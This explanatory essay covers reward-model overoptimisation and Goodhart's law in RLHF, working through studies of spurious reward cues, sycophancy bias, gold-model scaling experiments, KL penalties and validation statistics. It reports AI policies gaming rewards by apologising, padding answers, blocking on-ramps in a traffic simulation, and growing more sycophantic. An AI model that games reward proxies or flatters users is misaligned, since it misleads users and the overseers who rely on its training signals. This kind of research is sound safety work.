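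Suppose 30% of preferred answers contain an apology and 10% of rejected ones do, because careful answers happen to be more polite. If apologies occur independently within each pair, then among pairs where exactly one answer apologises, the apologetic answer wins 79% of the time (0.27 against 0.07). A reward model that had only this cue would add about 1.35 points for an apology. This would help predict which existing answer people preferred, but anyone could raise a bad answer's score by adding "I'm sorry". A model that also recognised carefulness could learn to give the apology no credit, but carefulness is much harder to recognise than a word.

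Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. During training, the policy apologised persistently, its rewards became inflated, and the run collapsed. This single case does not show how common such failures are. It closely resembles the case of the farewells in Meta's hearts experiment.

Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing. *R-Align* (2026) used another language model to check whether these reasons were consistent with reference judgements. It counted cases of "spurious correctness", where the reward model picked the right answer but gave an unsound justification. The rate for RRM-32B was 59.0% on the HelpSteer3 benchmark and 36.7% on RewardBench2, and the rates for Qwen3-14B were 40.0% and 20.1%. A written justification may not be the real basis for a choice, and the checking model can make mistakes,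 but these rates are high enough to suggest that many correct choices rest on cues that could fail elsewhere.

Length is another common cue. Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, by the ordinary procedure with a fixed reward model, and its answers became 43% longer on average. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with a competitor's, the trained model's win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.0%, a gain of 10.2 points. After a statistical adjustment for length, the gain was 6.4 points (from 15.5% to 21.9%). On this measure, most of the improvement was real, but a substantial part came from longer answers.

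### A measured bias towards agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They added a user's error to factual questions, using phrases such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers endorsing the error and 64 correcting it, and publicly available reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers endorsing the error scored higher on average.

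These scores also predicted the effect of optimisation. Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-n to a standard chatbot. As n increased, the chosen answers agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The same reward model therefore made the chatbot more truthful on most prompts but more sycophantic on a large minority, so an average over all the prompts could hide the increase in sycophancy.

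The experiment doesn't establish where the preference for agreement came from. It tested finished reward models, so the cause could be biased judges or a cue that the models learned by accident. But Shapira and colleagues also prove that biased judges would be enough. They assume unlimited comparisons and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, which leaves no random error and no accidental cues. Under these conditions, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when this quantity is positive:

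B = average of log[p/(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that judges prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one, and the average covers all such pairs.

Because B averages log-odds, strong preferences count for more than weak ones. In a hypothetical comparison of one agreeing answer with ten corrections, judges prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but 99% prefer the tenth correction to the agreeing answer. The nine mild preferences contribute about 0.41 each and the strong one contributes −4.60, so B is about −0.09. The average reward slightly favours correction, even though judges usually prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten comparisons. A few outstanding corrections in the data can therefore offset a widespread mild bias towards agreement on average.

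Judges might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. The hearts and thumbs-up ratings described earlier came from people judging answers to their own messages, so if the conjecture is right, feedback from live users is especially prone to this bias.

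### The parallel with A/B testing

Reward-model training has the same basic structure as choosing product changes by a stable proxy.

| | A/B testing | Reward-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy target | Long-term retention, measured in one test | Quality of answers, judged by individual people |
| Smoothed proxy | Short-term metrics, weighted using past tests | A score fitted to many comparisons |
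| What is selected | One of a few versions of a product | A policy, from a vast range of possible ones |
| Separate check | The target itself, measured later or on more users | New human judgements, another model, or tests of the task |

A reward model's errors are almost entirely bias, because it gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas clicks have fresh sampling noise in every A/B test. The noise ratio in the earlier formula for proxy quality is therefore close to zero, and quality depends only on how closely the scores follow the target. Scoring the same answer again repeats any mistake, so it can't expose one.

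Reward model training also involves far more candidates than A/B testing. The 15 Netflix tests compared 50 variants, each designed to improve the product, and an error in the proxy could affect the choice only if one of those variants happened to trigger it. Huang and colleagues' training run scored 51,200 answers and adjusted the policy after every batch to produce more of whatever had scored well. The space of possible answers was enormous, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ sequences of 20 words. A flaw in the score that affects one answer in a thousand would probably never matter in an A/B test, but it would show up dozens of times in this run, and each time training would make it more common.

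Training also moves the policy away from the data used to fit the reward model. That data consists of judges' comparisons of answers written by the starting policy or similar models. As the policy changes, it writes answers unlike any the judges saw. For example, the judges may have compared answers with one apology and none, but never an answer with ten. The reward model still scores that answer, by extrapolation. Huang and colleagues identify this growing mismatch between a fixed reward model and a changing policy as a central cause of overoptimisation. The KL penalty slows this shift, but it penalises departures from the starting policy whether or not they improve the answers.

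A/B testers, who face a milder version of this problem, can check their proxy against past tests in which they measured the target. To do the same, reward model developers need some judgements that are closer to the target than the ones they trained on, such as those of experts.

### When cheap judgements reduce the need for experts

Expert judgements are expensive, so developers would like to learn as much as possible from cheaper ones. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which this is possible in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (*Sample complexity* is the number of examples needed to learn something to a given accuracy.) In their example, a few judgements come from an experienced doctor and many come from student doctors. Even unlimited data from the students would only teach a model to behave like a student. Pooling the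 two sets wouldn't help much, because the students' judgements would outweigh the expert's.

The students' data can still teach the model how to group patients and how to phrase medical advice, which leaves less for the expert data to teach. Zhu and colleagues prove this under four conditions:

- **Same grouping.** The expert treats two prompts alike exactly when the students do. Both might put two patients with morning headaches in the same group, though the students blame stress and the expert orders a test.
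- **Same range of advice.** Every pattern of response that the expert uses is one that the students use for some patient, even if it's the wrong patient.
- **Simple structure.** A short list of D numbers is enough to describe any of these patterns of response.
- **No sudden jumps.** If the students respond to two prompts in nearly the same way, the expert's responses to them don't differ greatly.

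When these conditions hold, the expert's policy is the students' policy with one small correction between its two steps. The model first learns from the students' data to convert each prompt into D numbers, and to convert those numbers into a response. Developers then freeze both parts and use the expert data only to fit an *adapter*, which changes one set of D numbers into another. In the headache example, the adapter would change the advice for the whole group from "stress" to "order a test", so a few expert judgements could correct it for every patient in the group.

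The students' data reduce the number of expert examples needed by reducing the number of dimensions. In Zhu and colleagues' bounds, the number of expert examples that suffices includes a factor of roughly (C/ε)^D, where C is a constant, ε is the permitted error and D is the reduced number of dimensions. Without the students' data, D is replaced by D′, the much larger number of dimensions in a general-purpose description of the prompt. If C/ε were 10, reducing the dimensions from 10 to 3 would cut this factor from ten billion to a thousand. The true reduction in expert examples could be much smaller, because the bounds give a number that is enough but may be more than necessary. They also assume that the first stage has recovered its parts perfectly, which is reasonable only if the students' data are very plentiful.

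The result shows that a badly biased proxy can still be useful. The students can be wrong about every morning headache, as long as they are wrong consistently. It is much worse if they miss a distinction that matters. If they treated morning headaches exactly like all other headaches, the two groups would have the same D numbers, and no adapter could separate them again. Zhu and colleagues expect student doctors to meet the grouping condition because of their training, but wouldn't expect it of crowd workers with no medical background.

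A conference poster by Zhu and colleagues gives a synthetic example that meets the conditions. The proxy's log-probabilities are the expert's divided by five, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The proxy therefore spreads probability much more evenly across responses than the expert does, but ranks them in the same order. A shared preference for agreement or length would be a harder test, because it changes the ranking.

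Developers can't fully verify the conditions without knowing the expert's policy, which is what they are trying to learn. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the conditions to decide whom to recruit. For medical questions, that would mean choosing judges who can recognise which cases differ, even if they don't know the right treatment.

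## What optimisation does to the gap between proxy and target

To find where overoptimisation begins, researchers have to measure the target at many stages of optimisation, which takes more human judgements than most can afford. In 2022, three researchers at OpenAI found a cheaper way to study overoptimisation.

### The gold reward model experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. This *gold reward model* had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and its score was the target. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They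 then optimised a policy against each proxy and could easily check the gold score at any stage.

They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and measured the distance from the starting policy by KL divergence. For best-of-n, this distance depends only on n. Rank all the answers that the starting policy might write by their proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank u, while the winner of n draws has rank u with probability density nu^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(nu^(n−1)) over the winner's rank, which works out as

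KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000 this is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For n = 60,000 it is 10.0 nats, so taking sixty times as many draws less than doubles the distance.

The average gold score followed a simple curve for each method. With d = √KL, and with the starting policy's score set to zero, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

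The researchers fitted α and β to the data separately for each method. For best-of-n, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises with d, and β determines how quickly the rise turns into a decline. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL is four times its value there. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

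If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 147 answers. The score falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and returns to zero at about n = 24 million. With these invented values, a developer who drew several times too many answers would lose very little of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the gold score well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite, but it fitted better than the alternatives they tried.

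Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold score substantially, while going through the same data four times made no difference. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same error on the held-out comparisons withstood optimisation equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or from data. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

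Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the same number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. The methods looked much more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

These curves show that the gold score declines but not why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can separate a proxy from its target, and more than one often operates at once.

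In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is the target plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves into a region where the observed relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. The proxy may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or conditions may change beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for. The hypothetical chatbot answer with ten apologies is a similar case, because the reward model that scored it had learned only from answers with one or none. *Embedded Agency*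 compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't pass through the target. For example, a teacher can raise a pupil's grades without teaching the pupil anything. Long answers may score well because informative answers tend to be long, but a policy can also lengthen its answers by padding them. Best-of-n is less exposed to this than training because it only selects among answers the starting policy already writes, and the longer of those are still more informative on average.

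*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this mechanism in their experiment because their models weren't capable of such strategies. They warned that their formulas might stop working for systems that were.

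### Why random error disappoints but doesn't cause a decline

Regressional Goodhart is unavoidable with an imperfect proxy, but in its simplest form it can't explain the falling gold scores. Suppose the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the answer's quality and X is an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then the average quality of answers that score u is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

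The fraction on the right is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the fraction is one half. The highest-scoring of 10 answers then has an average proxy score of 2.18 and an average quality of 1.09, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 has averages of 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and quality more than doubles, but choosing the highest-scoring answer is still the best policy, and drawing more answers still raises expected quality.

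Gao and colleagues prove this formula and use it to interpret their curves. They attribute the difference between the proxy score's slope and α to regressional Goodhart. Since the gold scores eventually fell, either the errors weren't of this simple kind or another mechanism was involved. They expect extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible for β, but the experiment didn't test this directly.

Average quality can decline with independent errors if very large ones are common enough. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the proxy is exactly right for 999 answers in 1,000. The remaining answer triggers a glitch that adds 20 to its score, whatever its quality. The table gives the average quality of the answers that pass a given threshold.

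| Keep answers scoring above | Average quality |
|---|---|
| no threshold | 0 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 2, good answers greatly outnumber glitches. At 4, nearly everything that passes is a glitch, because excellent answers have become much rarer than glitches. As the threshold rises, average quality therefore improves and then falls back to that of the starting policy. In this example, it would recover at thresholds above 20, where answers need both the glitch and some quality to pass. With a *heavy-tailed* error, it would not recover, because larger errors remain available at every threshold.

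An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its starting level. If the error is independent but its tail is light enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

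A proxy error that is independent of answer quality can't make the selected answers worse on average than the starting policy's, however heavy the error's tail. A better answer always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a worse one, so selection may fail to improve quality but can't favour bad answers. Average quality can fall below the starting level only if high errors tend to occur in low-quality answers.

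This seems to be what happens with real reward models. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chatbot with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores, but those they found were too improbable, and their scores too modest, to matter. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline in the OpenAI experiment to errors that depend on quality. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested, or that a more powerful search would find larger errors.

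Selecting for high proxy scores can fail when the size of the proxy's errors depends on answer quality, even if the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers whose errors happen to be large and positive, and no amount of selection will find the very good ones.

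### When the correlation breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this dependence. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the target on the behaviour of some starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy does worse on the target than the starting policy did. This is narrower than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, which includes any case where the proxy and the target rank two policies in opposite orders.

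Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The target is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the self-driving cars imitate human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The true reward, the negative of commuting time, fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. In all five environments in the study, including one with a chatbot, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the starting policy, but optimising the proxy without restraint lowered the true reward.

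The original correlation between proxy and target did not reveal the problem because it averages over the starting policy's behaviour, and human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp for good. Suppose that one chatbot answer in 10,000 scores 6 standard deviations above average on the proxy and 6 below on the target. Such answers change the correlation by only about 0.004. The candidates in a best-of-10 selection will almost never include one, while those in a best-of-1,000 selection have about a 10% chance of including one. In a best-of-60,000 selection the chance is 99.8%, and the bad answer will usually be selected.

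Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how much damage this can do. If r is the correlation under the starting policy, then

gain in target ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy. Here χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. For each behaviour, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one; χ² is the average of this ratio under the new policy, minus 1.

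The inequality follows from writing the proxy as r times the target plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target under the starting policy. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − r²)χ²) to the proxy's gain, and the rest must come from the target.

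For best-of-n, χ² equals (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so under the inequality, the correlation needed to guarantee that the target doesn't fall rises quickly with n. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the required correlation is as follows.

| n | χ² | Gain in proxy | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 3.24 | 0.99 |

A proxy with a correlation of 0.7 is therefore safe for choosing the best of 10 answers, whatever form its errors take, but the same correlation guarantees nothing for the best of 1,000. These are worst-case results, and a proxy with milder errors could do well when choosing from many more answers, as the one with independent normal errors did. But a developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which kind of errors the proxy has.

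### What a KL penalty can and can't prevent

In the OpenAI experiment, the usual KL penalty had an effect similar to *early stopping*, which means ending training before the proxy reaches its maximum. The penalised policy settled at a smaller KL, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised run at the same KL. The penalty widened the gap between proxy and target because it raised the proxy score at a given KL without improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

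Stopping early can still be useful. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, which again used a larger reward model as the target, the starting policy scored 16.37. Unrestrained optimisation lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. A penalty on √χ² reached 16.94, but the difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

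There is reason to expect the χ² divergence to do better than KL, because it more strongly discourages answers that the starting policy would almost never write, which are the ones on which nobody has tested the proxy. If the new policy produces an answer 22,000 times as often as the starting policy did, KL penalises that answer in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio, which is about 10, whereas χ² penalises it in proportion to 22,000.

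The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising changes in each dose failed to improve on the starting policy. A policy could give slightly less insulin each time, which counted as a small change, and still leave glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the overall distribution of patients' states and doses worked much better, raising the true reward from about −72,600 to −47,600. The two penalties are equivalent in chatbot training, because one complete answer counts as a single action. They differ when a system acts over many steps, as in long conversations or when using software tools.

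If the error is heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose the probability of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 once in every thousand answers, instead of once in a billion, adds at least 1 to its average proxy score with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats. Producing errors above a million once in every million answers adds as much, with a KL divergence below 0.00003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t), either change would require about 1 nat. So with heavy tails, some policies have an enormous proxy score, almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They don't claim that training will necessarily find such policies, and a bounded or light-tailed reward rules them out.

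A developer using any of these penalties still has to choose its strength. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best strength for each type, judged by the true reward, and researchers in the OpenAI experiment could use the gold score to locate the peak. Developers outside such experiments have neither measure. The inequality suggests a strength proportional to √(1 − r²), but this requires an estimate of r.

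### How far a given amount of data can take a policy

A proxy trained on more comparisons should support more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If a developer has M comparisons and limits the policy to a KL divergence of K, the greatest attainable gain in the target grows roughly as

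√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Past a certain KL, further optimisation can't improve the answers, because the comparisons don't contain the information needed to find better ones.

The formula comes from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is relevant. The developer sees M comparisons, then picks an answer to a new prompt. The gain over a blind pick has two upper limits.

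Under the KL limit, a policy within K nats of a blind one can gain at most σ√(2K). By a standard inequality, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and this bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). At 5.9 nats, the distance for the best of 1,000, the limit is 3.4σ. Picking the best of 1,000 random answers by their true quality would gain 3.2σ on average, so the limit is close to what perfect information achieves. The limit also explains why gold scores rise in proportion to √KL at first.

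The data limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the new prompt. Choosing any other answer is a blind guess, with average quality. So even a developer who used the comparisons perfectly could do no better than the best of about 2pM answers. If p were one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.6σ, and ten times as many would raise that limit only to 4.2σ.

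Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that gets near these limits. It takes about √(2M) answers, compares every pair among them, and picks the highest-ranked one relevant to the prompt, considering fewer candidates if K is small. In the long run, its gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit. The same holds when the judgements are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, because an answer's share of wins over many comparisons averages out the noise.

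To test the formula, the researchers repeated the OpenAI experiment with newer models. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average gold score reached at any n.

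With noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold score, the line in √log M explained 95% to 96%. The results were similar when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a weighting of the answers that approximates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

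The gain clearly grows very slowly with data, but the exact formula is less certain. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M was more clearly the better fit with noiseless labels. Each fit rests on only ten trained models, and the two curves have similar shapes over this range. The gold scores for individual prompts also weren't quite normally distributed, so the data don't fully meet the conditions assumed in the formula's proof.

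Aouad and colleagues advise setting the KL budget at about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With M at 300,000 comparisons and p at one in a thousand, the budget is 5.7 nats, equivalent to picking the best of roughly 800 answers. Since nobody knows p for a real chatbot, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one. A developer with a working budget could add about 2.3 nats (the logarithm of 10) for each tenfold increase in data.

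The evidence for this advice is indirect, because the fits concern the height of the peak rather than where it occurs. The theory also limits the gain but does not predict a decline. The proof uses the best possible estimate of quality given the comparisons as its proxy, and optimising it never lowers the target on average. Real reward models are less accurate, and how quickly the target declines past the peak depends on the particular errors they make.

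### The gold model is also a model

All these chatbot experiments measure the target with another reward model. Gao and colleagues print some of the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a confused description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an explanation of how water gets into potholes and damages vehicles, which scored 0.55. The pothole answer therefore had the highest gold score of the three, though most people would say that the sponge was correct.

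One riddle is little evidence about averages, but it illustrates a general limitation. The proxies learned from the gold model's labels, so if the gold model overrates long or flattering answers, the proxies will tend to do the same. The published curves show only the errors that the proxies added to the gold model's own. The quality people care about could therefore fall while the gold score is still rising.

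Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and add that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Laidlaw and colleagues encountered the problem in their chatbot experiment, where the large reward model that stood for the true reward could itself be hacked with enough optimisation. They therefore left out a comparison they had made in their other environments, where they trained a policy on the true reward to see how well it could do. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

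## What a separate measure can show: the arithmetic

A check that shares errors with the proxy will hide some of the damage. We can calculate how much in the example below, which uses invented numbers.

Let V be the target, such as the true quality of an answer. The proxy is P = V + X, where X is the proxy's error, and a separate check is W = V + Y, where Y is the check's error. All these quantities are jointly normally distributed with mean zero, so zero is the average for the starting policy. Among answers with a proxy score of p, the average of any quantity A is then

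E[A | P = p] = p · cov(A, P) / var(P).

Suppose first that both errors are independent of quality. The true shortfall is the amount by which the proxy overstates the target:

p − E[V | P = p] = p · var(X) / var(P).

A team can't see this. It sees only the difference between the proxy and the check:

p − E[W | P = p] = p · [var(X) − cov(X, Y)] / var(P).

Dividing the second by the first gives the fraction of the true shortfall that the check reveals, which is

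1 − cov(X, Y) / var(X).

The table applies this to answers with a proxy score of 4, when quality and both errors have a variance of 1.

| Correlation between the errors | Average target | Average check | Shortfall revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 10% |

If the check's errors have a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy's, the check appears to confirm almost the whole proxy score, although half of that score is error. The size of the check's errors also matters. If they were twice as large as the proxy's, a correlation of 0.5 would hide the entire shortfall.

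### A check that points the wrong way

In the table, the check exaggerates an improvement that is real. It can also show an improvement when the target has got worse. Let var(V) = 1, var(X) = 5 and var(Y) = 1, with cov(V, X) = −1.5, cov(V, Y) = 0 and cov(X, Y) = 1.5. The proxy now tends to overrate worse answers, as a reward model might if it favoured flattery, and the check shares part of that error. Then

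- var(P) = 1 + 5 − 3 = 3
- cov(V, P) = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5
- cov(W, P) = 1 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 1.

At a proxy score of 3, the target averages −0.5 and the check averages +1. The answers are worse than the starting policy's, but the proxy and the check have both gone up.

Ordinary validation of the check wouldn't expose this. Across all answers, the check has a correlation of 0.71 with the target, which would be respectable for a measure of answer quality. Its correlation with the proxy is 0.41, so it seems to support the proxy too. The difference between proxy and check wouldn't expose the problem either. The check reveals 2 points of a true shortfall of 3.5, or 57%, a larger share than in the middle row of the table, where the target really had improved. Even a correlation of 0.22 between the errors, instead of 0.67, would have been enough to hide the decline, because the check would have stayed at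 zero.

The proxy in this example correlates negatively with the target (−0.29), so nobody would knowingly choose it. The numbers better describe the answers that optimisation eventually reaches. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate the correlation between measure and goal among only the options that score highest on the measure, and show that it can be close to zero or negative there even if the measure works well overall.

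Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when the target rises in the normally distributed case. With the symbols used here, the target changes by

[var(V) + cov(V, X)] / [var(V) + var(X) + 2cov(V, X)]

for each point on the proxy, which is −1/6 in the example. The target can fall only if cov(V, X) is below −var(V), and that is possible only if the proxy's error varies more than quality does. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore prove that optimisation keeps raising the target whenever quality varies more than the error. This guarantee may weaken as a model improves, because once nearly all its answers are good, little variation in quality is left to outweigh the proxy's errors.

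### Regression to the mean or a real decline

In the first row of the table, the check is 2 points below the proxy even though the selected answers are much better than average. This gap is regression to the mean, the effect behind regressional Goodhart. It appears because an independent check doesn't repeat the chance errors that raised the proxy scores. *Embedded Agency* describes the Bayesian remedy, which is to shrink the proxy score towards typical values.

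A team can use the same calculation to predict its check score. Before optimising, the team scores a sample of the starting policy's answers on both measures and fits a line that predicts the check from the proxy. With unit variances and independent errors, the line has a slope of one half, so a proxy score of 4 predicts a check score of 2. A result near 2 would be ordinary regression to the mean, while a result near 1 would suggest that the relation between the measures had changed.

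In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how much a policy exploits the proxy. But part of any such gap is regression to the mean, which would occur even if the target were still rising. A weakening correlation between proxy and target is similarly ambiguous. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that, when scores are normally distributed, the correlation among the selected answers falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, even while the target keeps rising. With independent errors and unit variances, the correlation is 0.71 among all answers and 0.30 among the top 1%, whose target scores average 1.9 standard deviations above the overall mean. The correlation drops because the selected answers all have similar proxy scores.

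A team can learn more from the direction of the check. The previous section showed that independent normal errors can't make the target fall, so a check that starts to fall during optimisation while the proxy keeps rising needs another explanation. When the proxy and the check share errors that push both up, a falling check is especially strong evidence that the target is falling, because it must be falling fast enough to outweigh the shared error.

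Shared error also makes the check's score start falling too late. In the previous section's example, the gold score was d(1 − 0.25d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and it peaked at 1 when d = 2. A check equal to the gold score plus an error that grew by 0.5 for each unit of d would peak at d = 3, where the gold score has dropped to 0.75. A team that stopped at the check's peak would be choosing the best of about 22,000 answers when it should have chosen the best of about 147.

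A fall in the check's score can be a false alarm if the check wrongly penalises better answers. Participants in Naveed and Fain's user studies rated the more accurate chatbot as less satisfying, so satisfaction ratings could fall as accuracy improved. A fall no larger than chance would produce can also be a false alarm.

### The noise comes back at validation

Teams adopt a proxy because the target is noisy, and that noise returns when they use the target as a check. Suppose judges prefer a chatbot's answers to a fixed competitor's 60% of the time before further optimisation and 55% of the time afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs

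n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.60 · 0.40 + 0.55 · 0.45) / 0.05²

comparisons for each version, which is about 1,530, or 3,060 altogether. The number rises steeply as the fall gets smaller.

| Fall in win rate | Comparisons per version |
|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,230 |
| 60% to 59% | 37,800 |

Careless judging increases the number of comparisons needed. If inattention flips a fifth of the labels, true win rates of 60% and 55% appear as 56% and 53%, and the team needs about 4,320 comparisons per version. Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number needed. Without these labeling errors, about 765 prompts are enough if the two results for each prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

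*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, a 2020 survey of language research, found that most human evaluations used too few items or raters to detect small effects. Large effects are much easier to detect. In the survey's example, if 65% of people prefer one system, a sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation to people who write new tests, so that they can decide how many questions to commission.

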